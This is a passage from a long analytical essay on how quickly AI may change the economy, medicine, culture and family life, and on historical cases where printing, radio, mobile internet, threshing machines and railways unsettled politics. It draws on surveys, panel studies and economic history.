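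AI's economic effects are still small. In a survey that Allwork.Space describes, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the past three years, and more than nine in ten reported no effect on employment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but only early and mixed evidence for the whole economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this fits either slow integration or the early part of a J-curve. The details favor slow integration, at least outside the technology industry. In a J-curve, productivity dips at first because firms are putting a lot of effort into reorganizing, but executives in the survey used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and most adopters had confined it to a few functions. Like factory owners who replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts,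 these firms seem to have adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it.

Still, AI is well ahead of where electricity was at the same age. Six years after the first factory motor, electric motors supplied about 0.3 percent of the power for machinery. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, people used generative AI for an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. By this rough comparison, AI was spreading several times as fast as electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as their model. They quote the same estimate of work hours to show how shallow adoption was, and the share is small. If AI's lag were one third as long as electricity's, it would last about twelve years, which is too long for Amodei's ten-year window but much shorter than the several decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

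Altman has moved toward their view. In *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*, an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, he said that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly but was wrong about the speed. He now thinks the economy has a lot of inertia because people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in familiar ways. He was somewhat glad of this, since it makes the transition smoother.

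He offered himself as an example. He could give much of his routine work to Codex, OpenAI's own agent, but he still goes through his email by hand, copies text between chat programs and keeps to-do lists, much as he has for twenty years. Cost, regulation and a reluctant boss can't explain this, so habit alone must be enough to slow adoption. His example also suggests that the AI Futures Project was too quick to assume that AI companies face no particular obstacle to using their own models, at least for office chores.

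However, Altman mostly blames the product for slow adoption. He compares today's AI to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had put it together in a way that changed people's behavior. If he is right, one good design could end much of the delay within a few years, and the slow adoption of 2026 would be a poor guide to 2030. But people bought iPhones much faster than the iPhone changed how hospitals or courts worked. Altman also has a commercial interest in this view, because his company sells the product.

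### How long one drug takes

New drugs are delayed mostly by testing and approval, since a doctor can prescribe a new pill without rebuilding the hospital. In 2024 Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He guessed that a drug that works very well would take about one year from start to finish, and cited the mRNA COVID vaccines as evidence. In June 2026 he gave a figure of seven to eight years for getting through the regulators. That figure is for an ordinary drug, so it doesn't contradict his earlier guess, but his medical timetable depends heavily on which of the two applies.

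If approval takes one year, researchers have the first nine years of a ten-year window to find a drug. They could also test ten drugs one after another, using the results of each to design the next. If approval takes seven or eight years, they have to find the drug within the first two or three years, and they get only one full attempt. At that speed, no drug discovered after the arrival of powerful AI would be approved within five years, the short end of Amodei's forecast. Running trials in parallel would give more drugs a chance, but it wouldn't give researchers more opportunities to use the results of one trial to design the next drug. Amodei expected success to take "a few tries". Three full tries in a row would take three years at the faster speed and more than twenty at the slower one, though many failures would show up early.

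More effective drugs should get through trials faster. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect compared with the natural variation between patients, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. That saves money and a lot of recruiting time. But it does much less to shorten the time doctors must follow each patient, which depends on how fast the disease develops and how long side effects take to appear. Researchers can tell within weeks whether a vaccine prevents an infection, whereas Alzheimer's disease progresses over years.

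Rentosertib, a drug intended to treat a progressive scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, gives an idea of how long an AI-designed drug takes to reach patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further development in about 18 months, by early 2021. It first gave the drug to people late that year. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters over twelve weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the placebo group. On September 9, 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in Phase 3, the large trial that usually comes last before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

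On that schedule, rentosertib would reach the market in late 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after its first use in people and ten or eleven after the project began. AI shortened the laboratory work, but the human trials are taking about as long as usual. A similar project started on the day powerful AI arrived would just miss a ten-year window. Phase 3 trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year, so the follow-up alone would take all the time Amodei allows for a very effective drug.

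This is only one drug, designed by much weaker AI than Amodei has in mind. A true cure for lung scarring might work so plainly that regulators would approve it after a small trial. But Amodei no longer counts on better drugs alone. In June 2026 he warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload" the approval system with new drug candidates. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, or early signs of benefit in place of long-term results. They could then switch as soon as the methods worked. His faster timetable therefore depends on regulators changing their procedures unusually fast, which departs from the picture of politics moving at its usual pace.

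After approval, manufacturers still have to produce the drug, insurers or governments have to agree to pay for it, and doctors have to learn when to prescribe it. For AI systems that diagnose disease, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts widespread use three to five years after success in research, including time for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. Doctors need less retraining to prescribe a pill, but governments also paid for the COVID vaccines and organized the injections, and few new drugs are likely to get that help.

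### The diffusion dilemma

This is a dilemma for anyone who expects both the cures and a familiar society. If AI spreads slowly, offices, schools and hospitals may plausibly look much the same in ten years, but most patients will still be waiting for the cures. Firms and public institutions will probably have to reorganize quickly if AI spreads fast enough to deliver the cures on time.

Fast technology and a slow society are easiest to reconcile if AI spreads quickly in medicine and slowly everywhere else. Technologies often spread at different rates in different industries, but so far AI has followed the opposite pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release, while health care is among the slower fields. It would also be strange if AI could run a laboratory and manage clinical trials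 but did little of the ordinary office work that uses the same skills. Employers would have to leave it unused for that work for years, out of habit or because the law required it.

Amodei proposes roughly this combination. He wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps create. To moderate the effects of AI itself, he wants binding safety tests and incentives to keep workers employed. This is a coherent goal and may well be a sensible one, but forecasting it means assuming that governments will speed up one part of the economy and restrain another within the same few years.

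Slow diffusion doesn't guarantee a calm society either. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter in May 2026 that their case for slow effects on jobs doesn't extend to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt the technology. A hospital has to get approval and train its staff before it can rely on a new AI system, but a criminal can use the same system to attack the hospital's computers on the day it comes out.

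## How fast culture and family life change

A firm or a hospital can put off a new technology until someone in charge approves it. Nobody is in charge of customs or family life, so they might change much faster than institutions do, or hardly at all. The best-known argument that they change slowly comes from the American sociologist William Ogburn, who proposed in 1922 that customs and institutions adjust only some time after material technology has changed. He called this delay cultural lag.

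### Cultural lag

Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. On farms and in small workshops, accidents were rare, and it seemed reasonable to make injured workers prove in court that their employers had been negligent. Factories and railroads made accidents common. Ogburn roughly estimated that such accidents killed 3,500 American men in 1870. But employers could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, that he had been careless, or that a fellow worker was to blame. The eventual remedy was workers' compensation, which pays injured workers almost automatically, whoever was at fault. Ogburn thought the United States needed it by some time between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had it by about 1915, so he put the lag at roughly half a century.

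American machines can't explain all of this delay, because Germany and Austria had machines too and passed compensation laws in the 1880s. American courts struck down early attempts in Maryland, Montana and New York. Once the change began, it was quick. Five states had compensation laws in force at the start of 1912, and 40 did by 1920. A forecast based on the very slow pace of American accident law in 1905 would have badly underestimated how much the law changed in the next ten years.

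Critics soon attacked the theory. In a 1924 review, *Social Change*, Floyd Allport objected that Ogburn treated culture as separate from human action, even though people invent the machines and hold on to the customs. Others doubted that a lag was a neutral measurement. To date its beginning, Ogburn had to decide when the old law stopped being good enough, and a factory owner of 1870 would have chosen a different year or none at all. According to *Sociology and Scientism*, sociologists to Ogburn's left raised similar doubts in the 1930s, but *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* finds that the theory stayed popular into the 1950s.

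Ogburn was more careful than many people who borrowed his phrase. He accepted that ideas sometimes change first. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* gives his example of early Buddhist India, where religion drove changes in the rest of the culture. He also thought that only part of family life adapts to technology. Factories and cities took weaving, job training and much of the care of the old out of the home, but he didn't regard affection as mainly an adjustment to material conditions. This is close to Altman's view that people will still love their families. But families in 1922 worked, learned and grew old quite differently from families in 1822.

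### Rosa's three accelerations

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks people confuse three processes when they say everything is speeding up. Technological acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means jobs, habits and relationships change more often. The acceleration of the pace of life means people fit more activities into each day.

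Rosa argues in *What Is Social Acceleration?* that none of these follows logically from another. Faster machines ought to make life calmer, because they free up time. Life becomes more hurried only if the amount people do grows faster than the speed at which machines let them do it. If trains go twice as fast but people travel three times as far, they spend 50% more time on trains. Rosa cites American research from the 1970s in which owners of dishwashers and washing machines saved no time at home, apparently because they did housework more often or more thoroughly.

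In *Aceleración social*, Rosa (2011) defines social change using the philosopher Hermann Lübbe's idea of a "contraction of the present". The present here means the period in which past experience is still a good guide to what will happen. If a father's advice on finding a job is useless by the time his daughter needs it, the present of the job market is shorter than a generation. Rosa applies this idea to work and family, which he thinks once changed over several generations, then from one generation to the next, and now within a single lifetime, as people switch jobs and partners. He admits, though, that sociologists have no agreed way to measure the rate of social change.

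If Rosa is right, it is logically possible for technology to speed up while society changes slowly. AI could design drugs a hundred times faster without changing how people marry or raise children. But he also thinks that in practice, in modern societies, each of the three kinds of acceleration tends to cause the others.

### How settled adults' attitudes are

The best evidence that culture changes slowly comes from asking the same people the same questions several times. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses 183 measures of attitudes and behavior from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers for the survey questioned three groups of people three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

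Their test relies on the third answer. Suppose a woman says no in 2008 and yes in 2010. If she has really changed her mind, her 2010 answer is the better guide to what she will say in 2012. If she has a settled view and one of the answers was a passing mood or a mistake, the two are equally good guides. The model is:

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means views are settled, and a φ closer to 1 means changes tend to last.

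Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change in 75 of the 183 items. For most of the rest, φ was only a little above 0.5. When asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these had all been stray answers, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the total, seem to have changed their minds for good. No item showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of people. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people under 30 were still making up their minds.

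Over the same years, smartphones went from a novelty to something most American adults owned, yet individuals hardly changed their views on gender, race and family. That supports the chief executives' picture. But if a technology had shifted everyone's views in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α would have absorbed the shift and φ would not have reflected it. Careless answers also push φ toward 0.5, which makes people look more settled than they are.

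Later studies differ on how much adults change, though perhaps by less than it seems. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 items in five countries and finds that changes within a person are common but generally small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to panel studies that follow people for much longer, in which attitudes change after major life transitions. If AI caused many more of these transitions, for example by putting people out of work, attitudes might become less settled than they were in 2014.

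If adults rarely change their minds, public opinion changes slowly, mostly because older people die and younger people replace them. Suppose adult life lasts sixty years and new adults replace about one sixtieth of the adult population each year. Even if 80 percent of the new adults held an opinion and only 20 percent of the people who died had held it, support would rise by just one percentage point a year, and by less than half that if people lived to 150. In a 1972 survey, more than 40 percent of American adults favored a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question, a decline close to the fastest that replacement alone could produce.

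### Marriage, dating and births

Support for same-sex marriage rose faster than that, from 27 percent of Americans in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015 in Gallup's polls. Under the generous assumptions above, replacement would have added only 19 of those 33 points, so many people must have changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey also found lasting change within individuals on all six of their questions about gay rights. Support for legal marijuana was also growing quickly, but they attribute that change mainly to new generations.

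One explanation for the fast change in attitudes to gay rights is that the issue was so prominent and that political leaders, including President Obama and some Republicans, changed sides. The internet may have helped campaigners, but this explanation doesn't depend on it, so nobody can confidently credit the change to technology.

The way couples meet, by contrast, has changed for a clear technological reason, with little sign of a change in what people want. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) combined national surveys from 2009 and 2017 that asked Americans how they had met their partners. Among heterosexual couples, essentially none who met before 1995 had met online, compared with 22 percent of those who met in 2009 and 39 percent of those who met in 2017. Around 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends, which had been the most common way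 since the Second World War. About 65 percent of same-sex couples who met in 2017 had met online.

Growth in the share of couples who met online closely followed the spread of new technology. It began growing quickly after the first popular web browsers appeared in the mid-1990s. According to *Internet access and partnership formation in the United States*, high-speed internet use at home grew from 5 to 74 percent between 2000 and 2009. Online meeting leveled off from about 2005 to 2009, then grew again after smartphones arrived, with phone apps accounting for at least half of the growth from 2010 to 2017. A researcher who saw only the plateau could have wrongly concluded that most people would always prefer an introduction from a friend. Rosenfeld told Stanford News (2019) that the stigma of meeting online seemed to have worn off.

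Of the couples in the 2017 survey who had met online, 89 percent had been complete strangers. Rosenfeld and colleagues had considered the possibility that the internet would work like the telephone, which mostly helped people talk to those they already knew. Parents and friends lost much of their say over who met whom within about twenty years, without any law or public debate. The internet doesn't explain the whole change, because meeting through family, church or neighbors had been declining since 1940. Once couples were together, how they had met made no difference to how happy they were or whether they broke up.

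Births have fallen about as quickly, for reasons that are much harder to identify. At the birth rates of 2007, an American woman would have had about 2.1 children over her life. By 2024 the figure was about 1.6. In South Korea it fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. Italy and Spain had already fallen below 1.3 in the 1990s, before the smartphones and social media that are often blamed for the American decline because it began as the iPhone appeared. Kearney, Levine and Pardue (2022), in *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession*, found that no economic or policy change they could measure explained much of the American decline. They suspect that younger adults have different priorities. Technology probably plays some part. Guldi and Herbst (2017), in *Offline effects of online connecting*, attributed at least 7 percent of the fall in American teenage births between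 1999 and 2007 to broadband.

### AI companions, language and schools

AI is too new to have had a measurable effect on marriage or births, but it has already entered some people's private lives. In the spring of 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion, a chatbot people can talk to like a friend, and that about half used one at least a few times a month. A third had used them for friendship, romance, emotional support or other social purposes. Yet 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI, so most seem to have added the chatbot to their social lives without replacing anyone.

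The long-term effects of AI companions on people are less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a study by MIT and OpenAI researchers in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialized less by the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may just as easily have led to heavy use. Four weeks is also very short compared with a friendship or a childhood.

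The effect on language is better documented. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became common. They estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024, the second year after ChatGPT's release. People may also be starting to talk like chatbots. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that speakers in recorded academic talks used words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers were probably reading scripts that AI had written, and using a few words more often is a small change, but it happened in less than two years and didn't need approval from any legislature or employer.

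Schools can move even faster. Los Angeles and New York City, the two largest American school districts, both blocked ChatGPT soon after its release. Los Angeles did so in December 2022, about two weeks after the release. New York City blocked it on school devices in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May.

Neither district could have known much about how ChatGPT affected learning, because students had been using it for only a few weeks. Officials can therefore ban a technology well before there is much evidence of its effects. If a ban lasted and students obeyed it, classrooms might look much as they did before ChatGPT, but only because officials had acted unusually fast.

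### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics shows what can happen when AI changes a profession's central work within a year or two. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, philosophers, historians and others met in Leiden to discuss machines in mathematical research. They complained, among other things, about tech companies' secrecy. Jim Portegies, who convened the group that wrote the resulting declaration, told Scientific American that after a 2024 result, Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

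The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) took eight months to finish and was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It had 2,616 signatures later that June. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for their results and give credit only to humans. It also asks them to consider whether protecting the values of mathematics "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Harris, who helped write the declaration, argued in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the main goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. A company that wants to prove a famous theorem for publicity has less reason to care whether anyone understands the proof.

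Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* quotes a *New Scientist* article in which Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, warns that mathematicians face their most severe danger in over a century. He thinks they should come together and reconsider what it means to be a mathematician.

Three weeks later, on October 1, the preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap still allows 24 papers a year, more than most researchers ever write, so it could stop the most prolific submitters without reducing the total much.

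Mathematicians have less control over who gets credit outside their own journals, and the declaration can't bind companies that never signed it. It states that AI models often fail to cite the people whose work they draw on. It also objects to announcing results in press releases or blog posts, often without a research paper, because these tend to emphasize the AI over earlier human work.

Mathematicians' methods and some of their rules are changing quickly, but their values have changed much less. The declaration defends proof, attribution and independent checking, which mathematicians cared about long before AI. Some mathematicians are also keeping their old methods. The Next Web quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist who endorsed the declaration, as saying he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI. Scholze has a secure position, but a doctoral student competing for jobs with people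 who use AI may not feel free to do the same.

Most cultures would probably respond more slowly than mathematicians. There are few mathematicians, they share journals and a preprint server, and an international union can speak for them. Parents have no comparable institutions, so a new norm about children and chatbots would have to spread from family to family.

### Different speeds within one household

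People's wish for love, children and company seems nearly constant, and no evidence from the last few decades suggests that technology is removing it. Moral views on gender, race and abortion mostly change from one generation to the next, although a prominent political campaign can speed this up, as happened with same-sex marriage. Habits that people can adopt individually, such as using dating apps or new words, can change within a few years. School rules can change in weeks because one office decides them.

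Behavior can change a great deal while values stay the same. In 2023, Americans told Gallup that the ideal number of children was, on average, 2.7, but they were having about 1.6. Altman would be right to say that these people still love their families, but their families are smaller than they consider ideal.

Family life can change quickly even at its usual pace. South Korea had about 438,000 births in 2015 and 230,000 in 2023, before AI could have had much effect. A school planner who assumed in 2015 that family life would stay much the same would have prepared almost twice as many first-grade places as the children born in 2023 will need.

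## When new technology destabilized politics

A government can collapse much faster than birth rates can decline, so the expectation that politics will keep its usual pace while science speeds up needs to be checked against past periods of rapid technological change. Economists have measured the political effects of several inventions, usually by comparing places that got them early with places that got them late or not at all. These comparisons are much better evidence than a vivid anecdote, but they can't measure what an invention did to a whole country at once. For example, if machines cause a riot in one village and the next village copies it, comparing the two will miss part of the effect.

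### Printing, radio and mobile internet

Johann Gutenberg developed his printing press in Mainz around 1450. In 1517, 250 miles away in Wittenberg, Martin Luther published his complaints about the Catholic Church, and by 1530 about a third of German-speaking cities had become Protestant. Printing helped Luther reach people, since his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. But historians have argued for centuries about whether the Reformation depended on printing. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of early printing, thought it ridiculous to call the Reformation the child of the press.

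Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether the printing press helped spread Protestantism in cities across Central and Western Europe. Printers preferred big cities and places with a bishop or a university, so simply comparing cities with and without a press would mislead. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. Gutenberg's assistants and partners kept the recipe for metal type secret, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, and Rubin assumes that distance had no other effect on a city's religion. By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. The journal version (Rubin 2014) reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

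Without the distance method, Rubin's estimates are only 9 points for 1560 and 11 for 1600. He finds no clear effect for 1530, when Luther's pamphlets should have mattered most. He explains that the Church was a major early customer of printers, so presses tended to open where the Church was strong and Protestants had a harder time. That is plausible, but it means that most of the effect depends on the assumption about Mainz. The archbishop of Mainz helped elect the emperor, and nearby cities may have differed from distant ones in ways that Rubin's controls miss.

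The effect of printing also depended on competition among local printers. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were already competing when Luther began. Those cities were also more likely to pass new laws on public education and welfare. In an article for the LSE, they report that one more printer in a city cut book prices by 25 percent. Across Europe, prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century, a total drop of over 90 percent.

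Once a city or a prince broke with Rome, institutions could change fast. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018) found in *Religious Competition and Reallocation* that the Reformation moved resources from religious to secular uses and changed the balance of power between religious and secular rulers. The reformers had wanted religion to matter more, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reallocation and Secularization*, describes "rapid economic secularization" in which rulers seized many monasteries. These changes may have been mostly limited to Germany. Pettegree and Hall question in *Reformation and the Book* whether what we know about German printing applies elsewhere.

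The press had existed for 67 years before any of this happened. Until then it mostly served the existing order, and the Church used it to print indulgences and propaganda for a crusade. After half a century of printing, an observer in 1500 could reasonably have concluded that the press was no threat to the Church.

German radio became a political weapon within ten years. Regional companies started broadcasting in 1923, with mostly unpolitical programs. From 1929 the government used radio to defend the republic and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler gained control of radio when he became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

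In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used the position and power of radio transmitters to calculate signal strength in 958 districts. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. They found that radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 but increased it in March 1933. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote instead of 18.2 percent in 1930, and 41.0 percent instead of 43.9 percent in March 1933.

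Broadcasters placed transmitters to reach as many listeners as possible, so districts with good reception were richer and more urban. Adena and colleagues deal with this partly by following the same districts over time, and they check that radio had no apparent effect on votes before it carried political news. The 1933 estimate is harder to interpret because by then the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

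Radio did not bring the Nazis to power. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, during the Depression and with hardly any airtime, and Hitler began broadcasting only after he became chancellor. That change of chancellor was enough for transmitters once used to support the republic to be used against it. Radio then helped Hitler consolidate his rule, but its influence depended a lot on the audience. Later anti-Semitic broadcasts increased deportations of Jews in towns with a history of anti-Semitism, but reduced them where Jews had lived without much hostility.

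*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) provides the best evidence on a recent technology. It uses surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, during the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and share videos on their phones. Over the decade, 39 percent of the people in an average region gained access. That reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent.

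Phone companies may have built networks first in regions where opinion was changing anyway. To check, Guriev and colleagues used regional differences in lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction, and confirmed their result. Earlier phone networks, which could handle little more than text messages, did not reduce confidence in government.

In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G over the decade reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

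Whether this counts as destabilizing is debatable. Confidence didn't fall where governments censored the internet, and it rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark. So voters seem to have learned true and unflattering things about their governments, and elections are meant to let them vote corrupt governments out. But news about corruption can't explain why only populists benefited. A fall of 2.5 points in ten years is far from a revolution, although small shifts in votes can decide who governs.

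### Threshing machines and stagnant wages

In August 1830 farmworkers in Kent, in southeastern England, began rioting, and the riots soon spread to 45 counties. The rioters burned farm buildings, broke machines and sent threats in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". With more than 3,000 incidents, this was the largest wave of unrest in English history. A main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farmworker's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

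Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to trace threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a machine on record and in 13.6 percent of the others. To test whether the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but no more unrest than other parishes before then.

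By this method, each additional machine caused more than six riots, which is hard to believe, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably inflated because the records are incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the records missed eight out of nine machines everywhere, six riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine. The poor harvest may also have hit wheat parishes harder and made people there angrier, with or without machines. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

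Machines were only one cause of the riots. Farmworkers had lost access to common land, Irish immigrants were competing for jobs, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Workers rioted less where they had an alternative to farm work. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes close to them.

The threshing machine was 44 years old when the riots began. It had spread slowly until about 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable. The political response was much faster. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argued in 2015 that the riots also increased support for the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote and abolished many corrupt constituencies. Caprettini and Voth's 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines*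 reported that farmers and inventors in riot areas adopted new technology and took out patents more slowly for decades afterwards. If so, unrest caused by new technology can also slow technology down. The published article's abstract omits this claim, so it deserves less weight.

Other British workers waited decades to share in the gains from industrialization. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 12 percent, and from 1800 to 1830 wages didn't rise at all. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about half, while the share going to profits doubled. In Allen's model, the new technology made capital more valuable, so its owners took most of the gains. They invested much of this money, and once there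 was enough capital, wages rose along with output.

Not all economic historians accept this account. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly, though Allen finds his data unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but finds little change in labor's share of income. Workers' pay roughly kept up with output when measured by the prices of the goods they made, but the things they bought had become relatively expensive. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of labor-saving technology badly reducing labor's share.

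Allen's figures are about pay, so any connection with politics is an inference. There was certainly unrest. Textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines from 1811, and in 1839 the Chartists brought Parliament the first of several huge petitions demanding the vote for working men. Parliament rejected them all. Yet Britain got through decades of poor wage growth without a revolution like those elsewhere in Europe in 1848, and it extended the vote to many working men in 1867.

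Output per worker was growing by about 0.6 percent a year during the worst of the pause. AI might bring about a similar change in a few years, and wages might then catch up sooner too. But in Allen's account, wages caught up only after decades of investment, and Parliament took even longer to give most workers the vote. Faster technology would not necessarily speed up either the investment or the political reform.

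### Railway timetables and the July crisis of 1914

Some historians think railways destabilized Europe by leaving its leaders too little time to decide. On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On July 23, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Russia ordered a general mobilization on July 30. The next day, Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing, and on August 1 it declared war on Russia. Britain entered the war on August 4, twelve days after the ultimatum to Serbia.

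Every major army on the continent planned to move huge numbers of soldiers by train, on schedules that staff officers worked out in advance. A country that started late might find the enemy already in position. Germany had the tightest schedule. It planned to capture the Belgian railway junction at Liège within days and defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready, so mobilizing meant attacking almost immediately.

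The British historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded in *War by Timetable* (1969) that these plans had trapped statesmen in a war none of them had set out to start. Stephen Kern added in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) that the telegraph and telephone had made diplomacy too fast for diplomats to handle.

Many historians reject the view that politicians simply lost control in 1914. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted war, or at least willingly risked it. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that the politicians knew general mobilization would probably lead to war.

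The timetables were also more flexible than Taylor suggested. The tsar approved a general mobilization on July 29, canceled it that evening and ordered it again the next day. On August 1 the German emperor briefly hoped that Britain and France would stay out, and asked to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible. Hermann von Staab, a general who had run the army's railway section, later wrote a book arguing that it could have been done. The general staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern deployment only the year before, so the rigidity was partly the staff's own choice. Austria-Hungary had waited more than three weeks before sending its ultimatum, so its government was hardly acting under time pressure from technology.

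David Stevenson's *War by Timetable?* (1999) emphasizes railway construction before the First World War more than timetables during the crisis. France was lending Russia money for new lines that would let it mobilize faster within a few years. This gave German generals a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917.

Nobody can measure how much the railways mattered, because there was only one July crisis. They probably did leave less time for talks in the last few days, when each government believed that another day of talking would give its enemies a head start. Political leaders made decisions much faster than usual, and very likely worse ones.

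### Huntington and his critics

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington offered a general explanation of such upheavals in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He wanted to understand why so many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America had suffered coups and revolts since the Second World War, although many were becoming richer and better educated. He concluded that modern societies tend to be stable but that becoming modern is destabilizing. As people move to cities, learn to read and follow the news, they want more and demand more from the government. He called this social mobilization. If parties, courts and other institutions develop too slowly to handle the demands, people riot and soldiers stage coups.

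Huntington summarized the argument in three ratios:

social mobilization / economic development = social frustration

social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation / political institutionalization = political instability

"Mobility opportunities" are chances to get ahead, for example by finding a better job. "Institutionalization" means how adaptable, complex, independent and united a country's political organizations are. Huntington didn't intend anyone to put numbers into these ratios, but combining them is instructive:

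instability = social mobilization / (economic development × mobility opportunities × institutionalization)

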